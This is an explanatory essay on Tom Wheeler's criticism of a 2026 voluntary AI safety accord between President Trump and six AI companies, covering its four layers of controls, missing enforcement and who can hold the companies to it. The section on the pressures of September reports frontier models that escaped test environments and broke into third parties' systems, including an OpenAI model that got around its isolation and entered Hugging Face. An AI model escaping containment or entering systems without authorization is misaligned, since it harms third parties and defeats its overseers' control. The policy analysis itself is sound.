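# Tom Wheeler's criticism of the "morally binding" AI accord between Trump and the AI companies

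## The accord of 29 September 2026 and how it came about

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page voluntary accord on the safety of the most capable AI models, which Trump called "morally binding". In early October Tom Wheeler argued that the accord is not enough because it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Wheeler is a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who now writes for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute.

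The accord is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and much of the press used his title. That title can mislead, because AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that far outperforms people at nearly everything. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, note that here it is just Trump's preferred word for AI in general. The accord deals with models that the six companies are building and selling now.

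### Frontier models and CAISI

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. A model at the frontier in January may be well behind it by December. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of data rather than writing out their behavior rule by rule, so they learn what a new model can do largely by testing it. They try to test risky abilities in a closed computer environment, where a model can try to break into a dummy target, for example, without harming anyone.

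The closed environment matters more than it used to because frontier models now work as agents. An agent given a goal runs programs, opens websites and takes many steps without a person approving each one. If it gets out of the test environment, any system it breaks into is a real one.

The federal body that tests such models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its testing already depended on the developers' consent before the accord was drafted. A company gives CAISI staff access to a model, sometimes before release, and they look for abilities that bear on national security, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or helping someone make a chemical or biological weapon. CAISI cannot require a company to submit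 a model, and it cannot keep a model off the market if the results are bad.

### Federal policy up to the summer of 2026

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked his predecessor's main order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. Nothing comparable replaced it for more than a year.

In the spring of 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation whose central request was a single national standard that would override differing state laws. Congress did not pass one. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress was still at an impasse at the end of September and that state legislatures were acting in its absence, mostly with narrower laws on chatbots and automated decisions.

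The White House had meanwhile prepared an executive order, a presidential instruction to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. The draft provided for a government review of powerful models before their release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony hours beforehand. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, had stepped in, reportedly warning about what a voluntary review might turn into. The next day Politico published the draft, which gave the government a 90-day window with a model.

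Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June, with a 30-day window. In PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, the consultant Craig McDonogh attributes the delay to pushback from industry, including Sacks. The article's title is fair, since the idea behind the order, that the government should see powerful models before the public does, is close to the one Trump had scrapped 17 months earlier.

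The rest of the signed order is mostly about hacking. It directs the National Security Agency to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of frontier models, the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, and the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting crimes committed using AI. The accounting firm EY's summary, *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), lists the order's goals as promoting innovation and reducing burdensome regulation, with agencies working "collaboratively with the private sector".

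By June the administration had accepted that the government should have some access to frontier models before release. It had also cut that access by two thirds in under two weeks, after people in the industry objected. Both facts help explain the form of the September agreement.

### The pressure of September

Over the summer, several developers disclosed that their models had escaped containment during testing. In the best-known case, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in August that the model had bypassed an internal mechanism for isolating it from the web. Meta also reported a testing incident that month. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026),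 Anthropic's total had reached four by the end of September. In each case, a Claude model reached the internet from an evaluation environment and then entered a third party's systems without authorization.

These are mostly the companies' own accounts of what their models did. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face breach and that executives had dismissed those concerns. Duball adds that executives had pressed for faster testing and that the appropriate security checks did not take place.

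Early in September an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned of AI's danger to humanity. Within days several heads of rival companies said that AI development needed to slow down, among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI now belongs to SpaceX. Amodei published a long essay with a plan for slowing it. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, explain that this agreement did not settle the matter because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind competitors at home and in China, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public (OpenAI said it would hold off for the year while it worked on safety). The industry's proposals therefore depended on the companies acting together and, to a degree, on government regulation. Trump pushed back against the idea of a slowdown.

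Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official whom Huamani and Chan interviewed, suggested judging AI companies the way people judge airlines, by whether flights run on time and don't crash. He said the public tolerates significant AI failures, though it does not tolerate airline crashes.

The Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in the week before the signing, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI. Trump did not treat this as the start of something larger. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him telling reporters the following Tuesday, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." The day before, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

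### The day of the signing

Trump began Tuesday 29 September by unveiling America.gov, a chatbot that helps people find their way around federal services. At the unveiling, before he met with the AI companies, he publicly promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and ruled out support for the "guardrails" that others were calling for.

The meeting took place over lunch at the White House. Jensen Huang of Nvidia sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left, according to a seating plan that Trump posted online. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and several members of the cabinet also attended. Trump and the executives spoke to reporters outside the West Wing afterwards, and the first accounts of what the companies had agreed to came from Trump's description. He posted the text of the accord on Truth Social, his social media site, late that evening.

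On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that is unrelated to safety but often appears in the same news stories. It makes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the federal government's term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Executive orders bind federal agencies, but the accord, which Trump also signed, is not an order and assigns agencies no tasks. An AI bill also stalled in the Senate that day.

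Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sardonically sums up the terms of the bargain as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The summary draws attention to the lack of any commitment on pace, which had been the subject of the public argument in September. The accord instead deals with how a company oversees the models it builds.

### The text, clause by clause

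The document consists of one page of text and one page of signatures, which is why some reports call it a one-page accord and others count two pages. Six people signed for the companies:

- Dario Amodei, chief executive, for Anthropic
- Sundar Pichai, chief executive, for Google
- Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive, for Meta
- Jensen Huang, chief executive, for Nvidia
- Greg Brockman, president, for OpenAI
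- Elon Musk, founder, for xAI

Trump's signature is the seventh. Altman did not sign, and gave the main speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Nvidia differs from the other five companies in that its main business is selling the chips on which they train their models. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop large models, are not among the signatories.

The text opens with the signatories' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and in a way that earns the trust of customers and the public. This makes each of the six companies responsible only for its own technology and assigns no responsibility to the government.

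Companies that train and deploy frontier models are then to set up what the accord calls "four layers of controls and audits". The fullest quotation of them is in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). In order, they are:

1. The company puts in place "robust internal controls". These monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They are also there to ensure that the models do not hack, or get into technical systems "in unintended ways".
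2. The company empowers an internal team to make sure that the controls, the monitoring and the detection are "operating as intended", and that someone puts right whatever is wrong.
3. The company partners with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", which makes its own assessment of whether the controls, the monitoring and the detection are working as intended.
4. The company designates an independent committee of its board of directors. The committee oversees the teams that run the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

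Internal controls here are a company's own procedures for keeping its models and staff within set limits and for detecting breaches. Alignment means roughly that a model does what its developers intend. The scheme resembles the one banks use, in which the people who run a risky activity control it, a separate team checks them, outside auditors check again, and a committee of directors hears from all three.

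Under the first item, companies are to ensure that their models do not hack. This is the only passage in the accord that comes close to specifying a result. Mascellino connects the wording with the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, and the connection is hard to doubt, because the wording describes models slipping out of test environments. The list of threats is less precise, since it gives three examples after the words "areas like" and does not say what else is covered. A company could monitor for much more than hacking and weapons, or for little more, and cite the same phrase.

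Every item after the first concerns the controls themselves. The internal team and the external auditor must both determine whether the controls work as intended, but only the team must also ensure that problems get fixed. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two different jobs. An auditor usually checks whether an organization follows a set of procedures, while an evaluator of AI models tests what the models can do and how they behave. A company can satisfy the accord's wording on the external layer with either.

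Besides the four layers, the accord calls for representatives of the companies to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. They would have earlier work to build on. Deutscher mentions a framework for AI audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025, with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large corporations. The signatories also wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations," and that they commit to the steps regardless.

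Readers have interpreted the sentence about codifying in different ways. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration is considering whether to turn the agreement into laws or regulations. Basu calls the reference vague and sees it as a way to keep a tougher federal regime possible. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose. The wording best supports Basu's reading. Nobody commits to proposing or supporting a law, and "may" and "over time" defer even the question of whether one is desirable. Still, six companies signed a text that raises the idea of binding rules without objecting to it, and people who want such rules can cite it when pressing those companies.

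Reporters also disagreed about how firm the commitments are. Deutscher writes of recommendations that the accord "urges" on developers, while the Free Press Journal reports that it "mandates" the four layers. The accord falls between a recommendation and a mandate, because the signatories commit themselves to the steps but nobody has the authority to hold them to it.

The accord may not require the companies to change much. Rugaber and his co-authors found that they were already taking some of these measures in some form or had previously promised to, and Deutscher says the same of several of the practices. She also cautions that the leading companies already had internal controls of this kind when the Hugging Face breach happened. An accord that restates existing practice can still be useful, because it makes it harder for a company to drop the practice quietly. A company with neither an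 external auditor nor a board committee would have to change more than one that already has both.

### What the text leaves out

The accord has no penalties, even for a company that appoints no auditor or ignores its auditor's findings. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

The accord also sets no deadlines for forming the committees, completing the first audit or repairing faults the auditor finds, and it does not specify how often audits must recur. A company that has done nothing by the spring of 2027 could still truthfully say that it intends to comply.

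The accord does not define its most important terms. "Frontier model" could mean everything a company releases or only its most capable system. "Independent" could rule out an auditor that earns most of its income from the company it audits, or it could mean only that the auditor is a separate firm. There is also no standard for "robust". The accord is one page long, which is too short for this sort of detail. The regular meetings on standards might supply some of it, but the people attending would represent the companies whose controls are in question.

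The accord does not require companies to publish anything. The external auditor's reports go only to a committee of the company's own board, and the public, CAISI, Congress and the other five signatories have no right to see them. This makes the lack of a penalty more serious, because customers, journalists and investors can punish a broken promise without the law's help only if they hear about it.

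The text also gives no outside body the job of checking whether the companies carry out the four steps. CAISI, which already tests frontier models by agreement, would have been an obvious candidate, but it has no role in them. The external auditor comes closest, but its task is to judge whether a company's controls work, not whether the company is keeping to the accord.

The companies are still subject to the law despite the accord's silence. OpenAI faces a class action in a California court over the Hugging Face breach, and the plaintiffs rely on a state computer crime statute that long predates the accord. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering. However, such suits come only after the damage that the accord is supposed to prevent.

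Academics who commented in the first days divided along these lines. Shri Narayanan, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom innovation needs, and pointed out that innovation includes making models safer. His colleague Robin Jia, a computer scientist, was wary of "so much faith in self-policing" and expected incidents like the recent hacks to have greater consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Wheeler's complaint, a few days later, was narrower than Pascal's and is in some ways harder to answer, because it starts from the oversight the accord itself provides.

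### What Trump and the executives said

Much of what the public heard about the accord is not in its text, most notably the phrase "morally binding", which Trump used with reporters to express his own view of the document. He also compared the accord to a constitution, as CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported. He praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing" and said they understood that they had to do it.

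Trump's most concrete additions were a committee and an overseer. He suggested that about ten people sit on a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise", and said that within days, after consulting the industry, he would name someone to oversee the agreement. In Deutscher's slightly different account, the White House was considering a ten-person committee on AI safety, and Trump planned to name an "AI czar" by the end of the week. Trump's remarks left it unclear whether the appointee would oversee only this agreement or AI policy more broadly.

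If he meant the first, the promise would partly fill the largest gap in the text. A committee that could demand the auditors' reports and publish its findings would give the accord an outside check. But Trump did not say that the committee would have these powers or who would choose its members, and signing the accord the same day did not make his promise to reporters part of it.

Trump said he would leave the checking to the companies because the models are so complex that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." This argument for self-regulation deserves more attention than it got. The developers know their models far better than anyone else, and an inspector without that knowledge might find little. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the accord, which relies on an external auditor to do something very similar. On models that people put to bad use,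 Trump said, "I believe we are going to nab them," and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would do it. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies for deceiving consumers.

Trump also announced that the executives had agreed to calm local opposition to data centers, the large computing sites that run AI, by giving more money to local schools or taking steps to lower energy costs. This too is a spoken promise, and none of the accord's four steps includes it.

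The executives were more careful about how much they had settled. Zuckerberg said that the accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do" and called it a start. (Basu attributes "a start" to Amodei, and both men may have said it, but Duball quotes Zuckerberg's sentences in full, so the words are certainly his.) Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety and described the developers as "moving together as one". Sacks, the adviser who had opposed the May order, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu took this to mean that he considered the matter closed. Speaker Johnson told reporters that technical progress had made the proposals in an earlier report by the House AI task force obsolete, which did not suggest that a law was near.

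Amodei, who had argued for a slowdown more insistently than the others, told reporters that the companies and the president could "win safely" if they worked together. He also said that the technology has "very real risks" and that "the mechanism, how we address those risks is still under discussion." He had just signed a document containing four layers of controls and audits, which he evidently did not regard as the full mechanism.

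## Wheeler's argument that the companies define their own oversight

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the federal agency for broadcasting and telecommunications, from 2013 to 2017. Under him, the FCC adopted net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic, and consumer privacy protections. According to his Brookings profile, *Tom Wheeler*, he had earlier run the trade associations for the cable television and wireless industries, which he went on to regulate, and he is the only person in both industries' halls of fame. He is now a visiting fellow at Brookings and a senior fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School.

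Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that under the accord the developers remain "free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight". He objects to the companies making that decision themselves, so his criticism would apply even if all six made it well.

### What Wheeler had written before

In *The empty national AI policy framework*, published by Brookings in March 2026, Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former assistant attorney general for antitrust, objected that the White House's framework for AI legislation listed AI's harms without asking who makes the decisions that cause them. They saw the concentration of decisions in a few people "responsible primarily to themselves and their shareholders" as a more immediate danger than machines escaping human control. A reader can therefore accept Wheeler's criticism of the accord without expecting an AI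 catastrophe. The contrast between the two dangers looks weaker now than it did in March, because over the summer models got out of their test environments, under testing arrangements that the companies had chosen.

Wheeler and Baer wanted AI policy to rest on accountability, access, agency and action. Access and agency are mostly about competition, or who can build on the big companies' models and computing power and on whose terms. The other two principles bear directly on the accord. Accountability means that the people who control AI answer for the consequences of their decisions. Action means rules, a way to make sure companies comply, and remedies when they don't. Six months before the accord was signed, Wheeler and Baer wrote that "without action, accountability is voluntary," which describes the accord fairly well.

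Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (September 2026) assesses the attempts to regulate frontier AI and argues that the labs have to decide with the public's interest in mind. That month he also discussed the current safety proposals with two Brookings colleagues, West and Galston, on the podcast *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them* (2026).

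Wheeler has viewed voluntary commitments more favorably in the past. In *Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation*, Wheeler (2023) saw "reason for optimism" about federal AI policy, citing among other things the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House had negotiated with major AI companies. He added that the Federal Trade Commission was responsible for enforcing them. Trump gave no agency that responsibility in 2026. This difference suggests that Wheeler objects more to the lack of an outside enforcer than to the commitments being voluntary.

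Brookings, which publishes Wheeler, receives money from Google and Meta, two of the companies he criticizes for signing the accord. A disclosure below the March Brookings article lists them, along with Amazon, which did not sign, as "general, unrestricted donors", meaning that their donations are not tied to a particular project. The disclosure adds that the findings are the authors' own and that no donation influenced them. Readers cannot check this, but the donations would give Brookings a reason to soften criticism of the accord, and Wheeler criticized it anyway. If anything, he has an interest in being critical, since the same page announces a book by him and Baer on the power of "Big AI".

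### The argument in steps

Put together from these pieces, the argument runs as follows:

1. Each company decides what its own oversight covers and how far it goes.
2. A company's commercial interest differs from the public's interest.
3. Nobody outside the company can correct its decision.
4. So the accord is not enough.

The claim about the companies' freedom and the conclusion come from the October article. The two steps between them are reconstructed from Wheeler's other writing, and he might connect them differently.

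The March article is the main source for the difference of interests. In it, Wheeler and Baer wrote that lost privacy, misinformation and concentrated markets came from business decisions to push risks and costs onto society and keep the savings, rather than from accidents of technology. In the slides for *Harnessing AI for Global Good*, Wheeler (2025) applies the idea to the technology industry's old motto about moving fast and breaking things. He takes "fast" to mean shifting costs and risks onto others "before anyone catches on", and the broken things to be the standards that had provided stability.

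The claim that nobody outside a company can correct it draws on the March article's call for enforceable obligations and its statement that "Power does not regulate itself."

The conclusion depends on all three claims, so a defender of the accord needs to refute only one. If a company wanted exactly what the public wanted, its freedom to set its own oversight would do no harm. If an outsider could overrule the company, a bad choice would not last long. And if the accord fixed the content of the oversight, the company's interest would have little influence on it.

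Wheeler's September article offers a standard for what counts as "enough": decisions oriented toward the public interest. An accord can fall short of that and still do some good. In Brookings' 2024 *With AI we need both competition and safety*, Wheeler and Blair Levin, another former FCC official, called self-regulation "commendable" but argued that safety required more.

### Scope and scale

The scope of oversight is what a company checks, including which of its models, which risks, and which stages of development and use. The scale is how far the checking goes. It covers how much testing the company does (an afternoon or six weeks), how often it tests, and what result counts as good enough. It also covers whether testers can only type questions, as a customer would, or can also examine the model's inner workings and training records.

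The scope of a company's safety testing can vary independently of its depth. A company might test one model thoroughly or all its models superficially. In public statements about safety, companies usually disclose more about scope than depth. If a company announces that outside experts tested its new model for help with biological weapons, readers learn which model and which risk were tested, but not how long the experts had, what they were allowed to see, or what result would have stopped the release.

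### Two companies that both keep the accord

Suppose that two invented companies, Alder and Birch, sign the accord. Each sells six capable models. They set up their oversight like this:

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Models | All six | Only the most capable one |
| Risks | Hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control, mass deception | Hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons |
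| Stages | Training, use by its own staff, public release | Training, public release |
| Full rounds of tests | Four a year | One a year |
| Auditor's access | Inner workings, training records, staff | The customers' interface, for two weeks |
| Pass mark | Safeguards stop 99 of 100 attempts at misuse | Safeguards stop 80 of 100 |

If testing one model for one risk counts as a single check, Alder carries out 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 checks a year and Birch carries out 1 × 3 × 1 = 3.

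Birch still has all four of the accord's layers. Its controls cover the three areas the text names, and an automatic filter runs all year, so Birch can say it monitors its model between tests. An internal team of two confirms that the filter is running. An outside evaluator spends its two weeks with the model and writes a report. A committee of independent directors reads the report and makes sure Birch fixes the one fault it identifies.

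The accord's test is whether a company's controls work "as intended", and the company itself decides what they are intended to do. If Birch intends its safeguards to stop 80 of 100 attempts and they stop 83, its evaluator can truthfully report that they work as intended. If Alder's target is 99 and its safeguards stop 97, its auditor reports a failure. Alder gets the worse report even though its safeguards stop more attempts and it has forty times as many checks.

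The example shows what the accord's wording permits, but it is not evidence that any of the six signatories behaves like Birch. The number of checks also doesn't measure safety, since three well-designed tests could catch more problems than 120 careless ones. But because both companies' reports stay internal, a customer or a member of Congress could not tell which company had the better tests.

### Three cases at the edge of the accord

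A developer can use a finished model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it, and may have it write code, run experiments or help build the next model. The accord's controls cover "training and deployment". If deployment means release to customers, they don't cover a finished model used only inside the company. The clause on hacking supports a broader reading, since it makes little sense unless it covers models before any sale. That reading is reasonable and probably the one most people would hope for. But each company chooses its own reading, and the only outsider likely to notice a narrow one is an auditor whose report goes to the company's board.

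Open-weight models raise a different problem. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine how it behaves. Some developers publish them so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, as Meta did with its Llama models and Nvidia does with its Nemotron family. As Wheeler and Levin pointed out in the 2024 Brookings article, anyone with the necessary skills can alter such a model, including by removing its safeguards. A developer cannot monitor copies on other people's machines, so nearly all of its useful checking has to come before release. One developer might test the model only as it ships, while another might hire people to spend a month trying to remove the safeguards and then test the result. The scope of both checks is the same, since they cover the same model and the same risk, but only the second developer would know much about what strangers could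 do with the model.

Danger thresholds best illustrate Wheeler's argument. A danger threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, at which a developer promises to strengthen safeguards or hold a model back. A developer that writes its own threshold also picks the test for whether a model has crossed it, and can change both. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, reports that Anthropic recently dropped its safety guarantee for new model releases, which he calls industry-leading. Anthropic explained that it no longer felt "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors pressed ahead. Nothing in the accord would stop a signatory from doing the same next year, and its controls would still count as working as intended under the rewritten threshold.

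Even when a law defines the danger, companies may still decide what to do about it. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier models, sets a threshold of 50 deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, considers that threshold reasonable but points out that the law only requires companies to report what they are doing to reduce the risk, not to halt deployment.

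### Whether the companies should decide because they know most

Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are too complex for outsiders to get into. A more careful version of the argument is that the developers built the systems, know where they tend to fail, and can change a test in a week, whereas a government rule might take two years and be out of date by the time it takes effect. *City Journal*, a conservative policy magazine, makes a similar case. Its article argues that consequential technologies always become political, and that self-regulation offers "the best prospect for sensible measures" on AI. It finds the same anxieties people have about AI in an 1881 complaint that the railroads had outgrown the government.

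Wheeler concedes much of this. In *Governing the AI Transition* (2026), he warned that legislating during a technological change is risky because lawmakers "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". According to Brookings' summary of the article, policymakers should leave the technical specifics alone and oversee how the technology's owners behave.

Technical knowledge cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. An engineer at Birch can say whether the safeguards will stop 80 or 99 attempts in 100, and what the difference would cost. But whether 80 is good enough depends on how much danger other people should have to put up with, and the engineer has no special authority on that. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* takes a similar position. It considers the companies' technical knowledge indispensable to oversight, but objects that when regulation is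 left to industry alone, private companies choose values for everyone else. The argument from knowledge is therefore a good reason to have developers design and run many of the tests, but a weak reason to let them set the pass mark or decide which models to leave out.

One could also object that the companies are less free than Wheeler suggests, because the accord's four layers set a minimum. But Birch does no more than that minimum with its three checks a year. The signatories could raise the minimum at their regular meetings on standards, but the companies would then be setting their oversight together instead of individually. Wheeler's wording already covers that case, since he writes of "the companies" and "their own oversight" in the plural.

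### Whether the companies' interests differ from the public's

Frontier developers have many selfish reasons to be careful. Breaches drive away customers and lead to lawsuits, and companies disclose both risks to investors in the prospectus. The day before the accord, OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, presumably to its own disadvantage.

Signatories have asked for stricter rules than the ones they signed. On 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety regulation based on what models can do, and would support state laws until Congress acted. Google made a milder proposal in June, when Walker (2026) suggested in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* that an independent body, backed by industry and overseen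 by the federal government, could set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. These requests suggest that the companies are not simply hostile to oversight. Wheeler and Baer come close to portraying them that way when they recall how Google, Amazon and Meta fought regulation in order to make their own rules.

But they fit the claim about interests better than they first appear to. A company that tests for an extra month pays for that month itself, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never be its customers, and it loses ground to any rivals that skip the month. So it can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still not follow that rule alone. Anthropic gave nearly the same reason for dropping its guarantee. In a 2024 article, Wheeler and Levin predicted that without enforceable standards for all companies, there would be a "race to the bottom"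 in which some companies cut corners and the rest of society bore the consequences.

The Hugging Face breach shows how a developer's interest can differ from the public's. The first harm fell on another company and its users. OpenAI may bear some of the cost through the class action, but that would take time and happen only if the plaintiffs win. Wheeler's argument requires only a limited conflict of this kind. The two interests agree on most of what a developer does, but they differ over the last stretch of testing, where more caution delays the release and the damage from too little would fall on others. The length of that stretch is a question of scope and scale, which the accord leaves to the developer.

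### Whether anyone outside can correct them

Courts can award damages, prosecutors can bring charges, and California can demand reports, so the claim that "nobody outside can correct it" is literally false. But none of them can make Birch test its other five models before those models hurt someone.

The federal government did not acquire that power earlier in the year either. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points to a clause in the June executive order stating that nothing in it authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models. No mandatory system exists yet, but the article says the same section lays groundwork that one could use.

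Baer and Wheeler (2026) argue in *Too little, too late* that antitrust enforcement cannot keep pace with fast-moving technology markets because it is slow and comes after the fact. Their subject is competition, so the argument applies to safety only by analogy. The analogy is fair, and safety is if anything the harder case. A court can still do some good by breaking up a monopoly years late, but it cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

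The claim needs to be narrower, namely that nobody outside the company can expand its checks or make them more thorough before harm occurs. That version is much harder to dispute, at least under American law, and it still supports the conclusion.

A later law would meet Wheeler's objection only if it contained something that the accord does not. Defenders can answer that legislation will fix the problem, and Rugaber and colleagues took the sentence about codifying "these steps" as opening the door to future regulation. But "these steps" are the four layers, which do not specify which models a company must check or what counts as passing. Congress could copy them into a statute word for word, add heavy fines, and leave Birch in full compliance.

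The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington group that favors limited government, raised a different worry in its response to the June order, *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*. It warned that government is no "neutral arbiter" of AI safety, because it already funds, buys and regulates AI and puts it to military use. Wheeler has reason to take this seriously. His Brookings profile lists a July 2025 op-ed he wrote for The Guardian on the Trump administration's "weaponization" of the FCC, the agency he once ran. If a president can turn one expert agency against his critics, he could do the same with an expert federal agency for AI, which Wheeler and Baer called for in their March article. Steven Koonin, a physicist writing for the Hoover Institution, goes further and lists problems of verification and self-interest among the hard constraints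 on any system of AI governance, public or private.

These are good reasons to be careful about how an outside check is built, who appoints its members and who can overrule it. They are weaker reasons to support the accord, because the risk of a biased overseer does not make it wise to let the companies judge themselves.

### Enough for what

Some people who find the accord incomplete don't consider that a fault. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it in many ways a positive step that charts a path toward a standard for self-regulation, though other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Zuckerberg called it a start. If the accord is a beginning, saying it is "not enough" is accurate but is not a reason to fault it.

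Whether this reply works depends on what comes next. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) takes a position between Londono's and Wheeler's, arguing that the accord can work only if binding enforcement or federal oversight supports it. Wheeler could probably agree. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) took the same position in July on an earlier proposal from AI companies. The sharper disagreement is with people who, like Sacks, seem to consider the matter settled now that the companies have accepted responsibility.

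Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, made a harsher argument on television on 4 October. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes her as saying, "Self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure." Her claim is about the historical record, so a few good counterexamples would weaken it. Wheeler's claim about scope and scale does not depend on the record in the same way. Even if every earlier scheme had gone well, the accord would still allow Birch its three checks a year. The record is relevant to how many companies would take advantage of that.

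## What "morally binding" means, and when a voluntary promise has legal force

Trump called the accord "morally" binding when someone asked him whether it was binding at all, as ABC News reported. The answer more or less admits that no court would enforce the text as it stands. But a company that breaks the accord could still pay for it, because a promise can bind in at least five ways:

| How the promise binds | Who can complain of a breach | What follows |
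|---|---|---|
| Morally | Whoever received the promise | Blame, and a duty to make good that nobody can compel |
| Politically | Officials, legislators, voters | Hearings, hostile bills, lost access and contracts |
| Through reputation | Customers, investors, staff | They take their money or their work elsewhere |
| By contract | The other party | A court awards damages or, less often, orders the company to perform |
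| By statute | An agency, a prosecutor or anyone else the law names | Fines, court orders, occasionally prison |

The accord has some political force. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, Speaker Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short and said Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel". The accord's text specifies no consequences, so any would depend on what Congress does later. Companies also risk their reputations, but only if a breach becomes public.

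A contract is the least likely of the five. Six companies exchanging promises can form one, but American courts look for definite terms and a sign that the parties meant to take on legal duties. The accord has few definite terms, and Trump's description of it suggests no such intention. No federal statute backs it either. California's SB 53 offers a limited route to enforcement, because it penalizes a large developer for materially false statements about whether it follows its own published safety framework. If a company copied the four layers into that framework, the state's attorney general would have something to enforce.

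### To whom the companies promised

A moral promise normally has a recipient, who can hold the promisor to it or release the promisor from it. The accord does not name one. Three recipients are plausible, and the choice among them makes a large practical difference.

If the companies promised Trump, he alone can easily release any of them, and it's unclear whether his successor could complain if they broke the promise. If they promised one another, each needs the other five to release it, but all six are competitors under the same commercial pressure and might be glad to release one another. If they promised the public, nobody has the standing to release them, since no one person can waive a promise on everyone's behalf.

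In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that people who deliberately lead others to expect something of them owe it to them to follow through, if the others wanted that assurance and have not agreed to do without it. By that test the public has the best claim, because the signatories wanted people to feel assured. The accord's opening refers to earning the trust of customers and the public, and Open Magazine reported that Zuckerberg stressed at the White House the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

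Trump therefore has no moral authority to excuse a company on the public's behalf. But although the public has the strongest claim to have the company keep its promise, it is the least able to press that claim because it can't see the audit reports.

### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

American law has no general rule against breaking a voluntary promise, but it does have rules against misleading people in business, and these cover voluntary statements. Suppose a company says publicly that it does or will do something, and customers or investors take this into account. Someone with the power to sue can treat the statement as a deception if the company never meant to do it, or if it doesn't do it and keeps talking as if it did.

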